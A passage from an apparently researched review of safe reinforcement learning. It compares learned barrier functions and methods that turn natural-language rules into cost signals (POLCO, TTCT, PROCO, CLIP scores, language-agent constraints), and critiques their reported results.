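The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a training shortcut. Without it, the quadrotor's collision rate was 9.3%, but training took about 25% longer. With two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor collided in 66% and 75% of trials. The new method was also sensitive to the score threshold for labelling a state unsafe, and the researchers used different thresholds for different tasks.

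This approach is promising when the reward changes, because the filter can in principle work with any task controller. The owner could replace a controller for cleaning floors with one for watering plants and keep the same filter. The experiments did not test this with a new kind of task. The filter may also be unreliable in places that neither the experts nor the simulated trajectories visited. For the simple robot, the learned constraint marked the floor far from the obstacle as unsafe because all the demonstrations stayed near the obstacle.

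A new robot needs a new barrier function because both the training and the filter use $f$ and $g$. If the new robot is less agile and its dynamics are known, an engineer can compute its tube by using the old constraint as the failure set. If it is more agile, the same calculation keeps the old robot's safety margin, and removing that margin requires new demonstrations.

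## Can a rule stated in words replace the cost function?

An owner who can't write a cost function and has no time to give demonstrations can still tell a cleaning robot, "don't get too close to the TV". Yang and colleagues give this as an example of a rule that future robots might obey. Their method trains one network to identify what a sentence forbids and another to choose actions based on the result. The first network doesn't depend on the reward, so an engineer can reuse it when the task changes.

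### From a sentence to a map

The method, POLCO, works most simply in a grid world where the agent sees the 7-by-7 block of cells around it. A network called the constraint interpreter reads the rule and the agent's view, and produces two outputs:

- a mask, which is a grid of the same size as the view, with a 1 in each cell that seems to contain something forbidden and a 0 elsewhere
- a budget, which is the number of times the agent may enter such cells

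Under one rule in the training data, the agent has special shoes and can walk on lava up to five times. The correct mask marks the lava, and the correct budget is 5. To handle rules about the order of events, the researchers gave the interpreter a memory of the states the agent has visited. If a rule forbids stepping on water after grass, the mask should stay empty until the agent steps on grass and mark the water from then on.

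The policy network receives the view, the mask and a second map that tracks the budget. In every forbidden cell, this map holds the number of violations so far minus the budget. With a budget of 5, each lava cell contains −2 after three steps on lava and 1 after six. The policy can therefore step on lava until it reaches the budget and then avoid it. When several rules apply, the software adds their masks, so the policy doesn't need retraining for each combination.

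Training has two stages. The agent first acts at random, and the interpreter learns from the recordings to predict the correct mask and budget. The policy then trains with PCPO, the projection method, on costs from the interpreter's masks. Yang and colleagues separated the stages because a policy trained alongside an unfinished interpreter would learn the interpreter's errors.

### HazardWorld

To test the method, Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld, a benchmark with 984 written rules for the grid world and 2,381 for robot tasks based on Safety Gym. Crowdworkers saw a picture of the environment, learned what the agent had to avoid, and wrote the rule in their own words. Budgetary rules limit how often the agent may do something, relational rules set a minimum distance from an object, and sequential rules forbid something only after a certain event.

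The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the texts and tested them on the other 20%, with new maps and new rewards. In the grid world, a ball, a box and a key were worth 1, 2 and 3 points during training, but in the test the key was worth minus 3. In the robot tasks, each map gained four more goals. The policy could continue training on the new reward, but it received no cost signal from the environment, and the interpreter did not change.

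Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches and 1.8 times fewer violations. Their main baseline was a single network that takes in the view and the sentence together and also trains with PCPO. In the grid world, this network broke the rules more often and in most cases failed to learn the new task. That supports using a separate interpreter, but POLCO also had a training advantage because its interpreter learned from correct masks and budgets that the single network never received.

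Removing the mask raised violations by two thirds, but from a level close to zero. That experiment also used the true masks and budgets, so it doesn't measure how often the interpreter gets a sentence wrong.

The transfer test is modest. An agent that has learned to collect three items must now avoid one of them, and a robot that has learned to reach a goal must reach more of them. Both changes are smaller than going from cleaning floors to watering plants. The sentences in the test were new, but the constraints they described came from the same set as in training. An interpreter trained on constraints about lava can handle a new sentence about lava, but it has not been trained on objects outside that set, such as televisions.

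Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could be much better, especially in tasks with complicated observations, complex rules or a need for planning and memory. As next steps, they suggest using more realistic images and finding a way to train the interpreter without explicit labels.

### Where the labels come from

Those labels come from a hand-written cost function. The software computes each correct mask from the recorded violations and what the paper calls "the cost specification", and it uses the true budget to train the budget prediction. Crowdworkers therefore wrote every training sentence to describe a constraint that had already been formally defined. The owner of a cleaning robot would start with a rule in English and have no formula for it.

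The method changes who has to write the mathematics. Specialists can write cost functions for a family of rules once, and owners can then state any rule in that family in their own words. This would help owners, but training still requires those cost functions, so Yang and colleagues' complaint about mathematics also applies to their own method.

### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

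Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, tried to remove the cost function from training too. They use language models that have already learned from large amounts of text which sentences have similar meanings. At each step, their method decides whether the agent has broken the rule by comparing two sentences:

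1. At the start of an episode, GPT-3.5 shortens the person's rule to a plain statement of what it forbids.
2. A program describes the agent's current situation in words.
3. A smaller language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold, the step has a cost of 1, and otherwise it has a cost of 0.

The agent then trains on these predicted costs with an ordinary Lagrangian method. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1. The threshold was 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in the robot task.

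The only extra training signal for the language models is a set of paired rules. A pair has the label $Y=1$ if both rules forbid the same thing and $Y=0$ if they don't, and training adjusts the smaller model to reduce

$$\tfrac12\bigl(Y-\text{similarity}\bigr)^2 .$$

Ten rounds with 128 pairs each were enough. This is an attractive kind of label, because anyone who can read can supply it.

With this training, the method detected 98.0% of violations in a grid world with randomly scattered hazards, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Without it, the figures were 86.6% and 87.4%. Agents trained on the predicted costs followed the rules about as well as agents trained on the true costs, and in some tasks had fewer violations. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made these agents more careful, since the method may treat a risky but permitted action as a violation.

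On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, the agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode. The average rose to 6.8 when the researchers did not have GPT-3.5 shorten the rule. A wordy rule may mention harmless things, which makes its embedding resemble descriptions of those things too. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked worst. Asking GPT-4 worked better, but still not as well as comparing embeddings. Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well asking a current model would work.

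Lou and colleagues state that their method needs no true cost at any stage. The agent never receives one, but the program that describes the scene, using templates a person wrote, does much of what a cost function would do. If it produces a phrase such as "on lava" only when the agent stands on a lava tile, it has already detected the event, and the language model only has to connect the phrase with the rule. Lou and colleagues mention image-captioning models as an alternative to templates, but those need labelled images for training.

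A person also has to choose the cost budget and the similarity threshold, and the threshold seems hard to choose for a new environment without some examples of true violations. The researchers did not test whether the method works when the reward changes.

### Matching a whole trajectory to a rule

A description of one moment can't show whether the agent has broken a rule about several moments. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule against driving after drinking wine. Its method, TTCT, therefore compares the text of a rule with everything the agent has done so far.

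One network turns the trajectory into an embedding, and a language model does the same for the rule. The training data pair trajectories with rules they break. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of other pairs less similar, which is how OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions. Another training term trains the network to produce a match only at the step where the agent breaks the rule.

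On trajectories and rules kept out of training, TTCT detected 98.2% of violations, but only 80.8% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 98%, but together these figures imply that only about 8% of the test pairs were violations, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92% of the time.

An agent that receives a cost only at the violation learns little about the earlier actions that led to it. TTCT therefore also assigns a smaller cost to each step before the violation. Under one rule, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for lava and 2 for grass, and regains 1 for water. In an example trajectory, TTCT assigned a higher cost to lava than to grass, and the costs rose as the agent came closer to running out of points. Under a rule against stepping on grass after lava, it assigned a fairly high cost to touching the lava, although the rule permits that.

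The way TTCT learns these smaller costs is less convincing. One part of the network predicts the episode's total cost from the rule's text, another predicts the cost of each step, and training makes the step costs add up to the total. Since both are predictions rather than measurements, this training term can make them consistent without giving the more dangerous steps higher costs. The step costs do depend on how similar the trajectory is to the rule, which probably explains why they looked sensible in the published examples.

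Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules for the HazardWorld grid and a robot navigation task, and trained agents with three constrained algorithms. The one not yet mentioned, FOCOPS, finds the best permitted policy near the current one and then fits the network to it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

| Task and algorithm | Hand-written cost | TTCT | TTCT without step costs |
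|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Lagrangian | 61 | 28 | 56 |
| Grid, PID Lagrangian | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 48 | 43 |
| Robot, Lagrangian | 26 | 19 | 35 |
| Robot, PID Lagrangian | 35 | 11 | 29 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41 | 10 | 23 |

TTCT had fewer violations than the hand-written cost in every row, with a similar or higher reward. Averaged over the six rows, agents broke the rule in 44% of episodes with the hand-written cost, 40% with TTCT's detector alone and 24% with the step costs added. Most of the improvement therefore came from the step costs, which give the agent an earlier warning. This may explain how a learned cost can do better than the function that defines a violation, since the hand-written cost was 1 at the moment of violation and 0 before it. The researchers did not compare TTCT with a hand-written cost that also rises as danger approaches.

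Dong and colleagues tested transfer by using the trained TTCT network, unchanged, on a new map where a wall of lava with a single gap divides the grid. A policy trained on the network's costs had a low violation rate, similar to that of one trained on the hand-written cost. This is evidence that the network can work in new surroundings. But the agent still had to collect the same items, and lava was already one of the hazards in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test a new reward or a new kind of danger.

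People again wrote much of the specification in code. A program generated the training texts by analysing recorded trajectories and describing them with templates. To pair a trajectory with the rule about health points, such a program has to count the points, so it needs a formal version of the rule. The researchers also wrote a function for each of their rules to check for violations, and used these functions to train the comparison agents and score the results. An owner can rephrase a rule that TTCT knows without anyone writing another function, but an entirely new kind of rule probably needs new templates.

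### Asking a language model to write the function

A language model can also produce the cost function itself, as program code. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, do this for agents that learn entirely from recordings of safe behaviour. A person describes in ordinary language what the numbers in the state mean and what is unsafe, and instructs the model to write a function that is somewhat stricter than the rule. The software then checks the result:

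1. If any recorded examples of unsafe behaviour exist, the function must flag all of them. The researchers allow for at most 100.
2. The function must flag a certain share of the safe examples, within a range that a person has chosen.
3. If the function fails either test, the software reports the results to the language model and asks for a new version.

If no version passes within the permitted number of attempts, the software keeps the one that came closest.

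The agent then learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings and uses it to simulate trajectories that end in an unsafe state. These trajectories show which safe-looking states already lead to failure, and those states approximate the backward reachable tube. If the cost function is strict enough to count 20 centimetres from the television as unsafe, the simulated trajectories can be shorter, which leaves less time for errors in the dynamics model to build up.

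The method, PROCO, can supply costs to several existing algorithms. The researchers report that it improved safety performance by more than 400% over the original algorithms and cloning methods in Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe recordings.

This comes closer than the 2024 methods to what Yang and colleagues asked for. The result is an explicit cost function, independent of the reward, that an engineer can read, correct and reuse for another task. The checks are weak, however. A function that misses 3% of unsafe states has about a 5% chance of flagging all of 100 independent unsafe examples, and the chance grows if the language model keeps revising the function against the same examples. Without any unsafe examples, the software can't detect missed dangers, because safe recordings can show only that a function is too strict.

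The simulated robots also suit this approach because their states contain separate sensor readings for each kind of object. A person can tell the language model which numbers give the distance to a vase, whereas a camera image has no such numbers.

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. When a person asks the agent not to bump into any plants, the model extracts the forbidden objects and turns them into logical statements. A small program called a reward machine then monitors the agent and penalises violations. The extraction prompts are written by hand, and the program still needs a way to detect from the state that the agent has hit a plant.

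### Scoring images against captions

Vision-language models, which connect images with text, might remove the need for a separate detector. One such model, CLIP, can score how well a camera image matches a caption such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". If the score rises before the crash, it could serve as an early cost without a hand-written cost function.

Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's danger score rises before a collision. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) shows a run on a simulated racetrack in which the score rises several steps before the environment registers a cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, looked for such a rise in the 40 steps before collisions on the same racetrack and found none.

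They also trained agents with a Lagrangian method and CLIP. The agent received extra reward for similarity to captions of good driving, and similarity to captions of danger influenced the Lagrange multiplier. The environment's cost still defined the constraint. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that ended with more than four times the permitted cost.

| Task | Lagrangian method | With CLIP |
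|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| Driving, medium | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Driving, hard | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Car among hazards | 13.2 | 12.7 |

CLIP improved results on the hard driving task, worsened them on the easy one and made no detectable difference on the others. The improvement on the hard task may partly reflect inactivity, since 29% of episodes there had no cost and almost no reward with CLIP, compared with 5% without it. On the racetrack, the researchers measured the danger score's effect on the multiplier and found it negligible.

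A month later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined what such a score responds to. They recorded cars whose policies never received the score, and compared the moments before a collision with other moments when the hazards were in similar positions. The score depends on how much more similar an image is to safe captions than to dangerous ones. It fell for about twenty steps before contact, but the fall was largest when hazards were far away, at 1.37 standard deviations. When hazards were near, the fall was 0.34 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no change.

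Negating the safe captions made hardly any difference either. All the captions described a racing car on a track, and the researchers conclude that the score mostly measures how closely an image resembles that scene. A car that has drifted off course no longer looks like a car on a track, and it is also more likely to hit something. The result also depended on the camera. On the racetrack, the score fell only in the driver's view, and in one of the other tasks it fell only in the view from above.

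With the same captions, a larger version of CLIP did give a danger score that rose before collisions, so better models may solve part of the problem. For now, an owner who relies on a caption about a falling television can't be sure that the score is related to the television. An agent's safety record won't show whether it is. In a driving experiment, researchers replaced the score's confidence value with a constant, and the rate of very high-cost episodes was practically the same.

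### Rules for language agents

A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, so it can take a rule stated in words as input. Several researchers have tried to learn such rules from examples instead of writing them by hand. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a CMDP and learns the constraints from demonstrations.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning constraints from good and bad examples, such as a polite answer and an abusive one. In their much smaller experiment, an agent receives its position on a 5-by-5 grid as a sentence and must reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. Despite the title, the main version learns a table of the estimated probability of a violation for each action in each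 cell.

In this version, the agent with the learned constraint averaged 0.83 violations per episode, compared with 1.76 for an agent without a constraint and 1.10 for one with a hand-coded constraint. None of the three reached the goal safely in more than about a fifth of episodes. When the researchers added another danger zone, the learned constraint again led to the fewest violations, 1.52 per episode, but they had given it new demonstrations with the new zone marked as unsafe.

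They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, with the learned constraint and report zero violations. It succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for DistilBERT with the hand-coded constraint, which had 0.08 violations per episode. The average and spread of the 20% figure are consistent with two of the ten runs always succeeding and eight never succeeding. Because the agent seldom reached the goal, its lack of violations is weak evidence that the learned rule is useful.

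Learning rules that people can read has also proved difficult. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) reports that written rules can help a language model whose parameters stay fixed, but that learning such rules from recorded attempts did not reliably improve performance overall. The experiments used two small models and three text benchmarks, none of them safety-critical. The rules that helped came from people who had information the learning method lacked.

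A correct rule may still have little effect if the agent only reads it. *MetaAct* (2026) compares two ways of using the same evidence from an agent's past attempts. Adding rules based on that evidence to the agent's instructions as text lowered its score on SciWorld, a benchmark for language agents, by 0.15 points. Turning the rules into executable checks, which stop a forbidden action before the agent takes it, raised the score by 10.15 points. Most of these rules help the agent complete tasks rather than prevent harm, but the difference between stating a rule and enforcing it matters for safety too. A language agent can have "don't get too close to the TV" in its instructions and still drive into the television, unless a program checks the distance.
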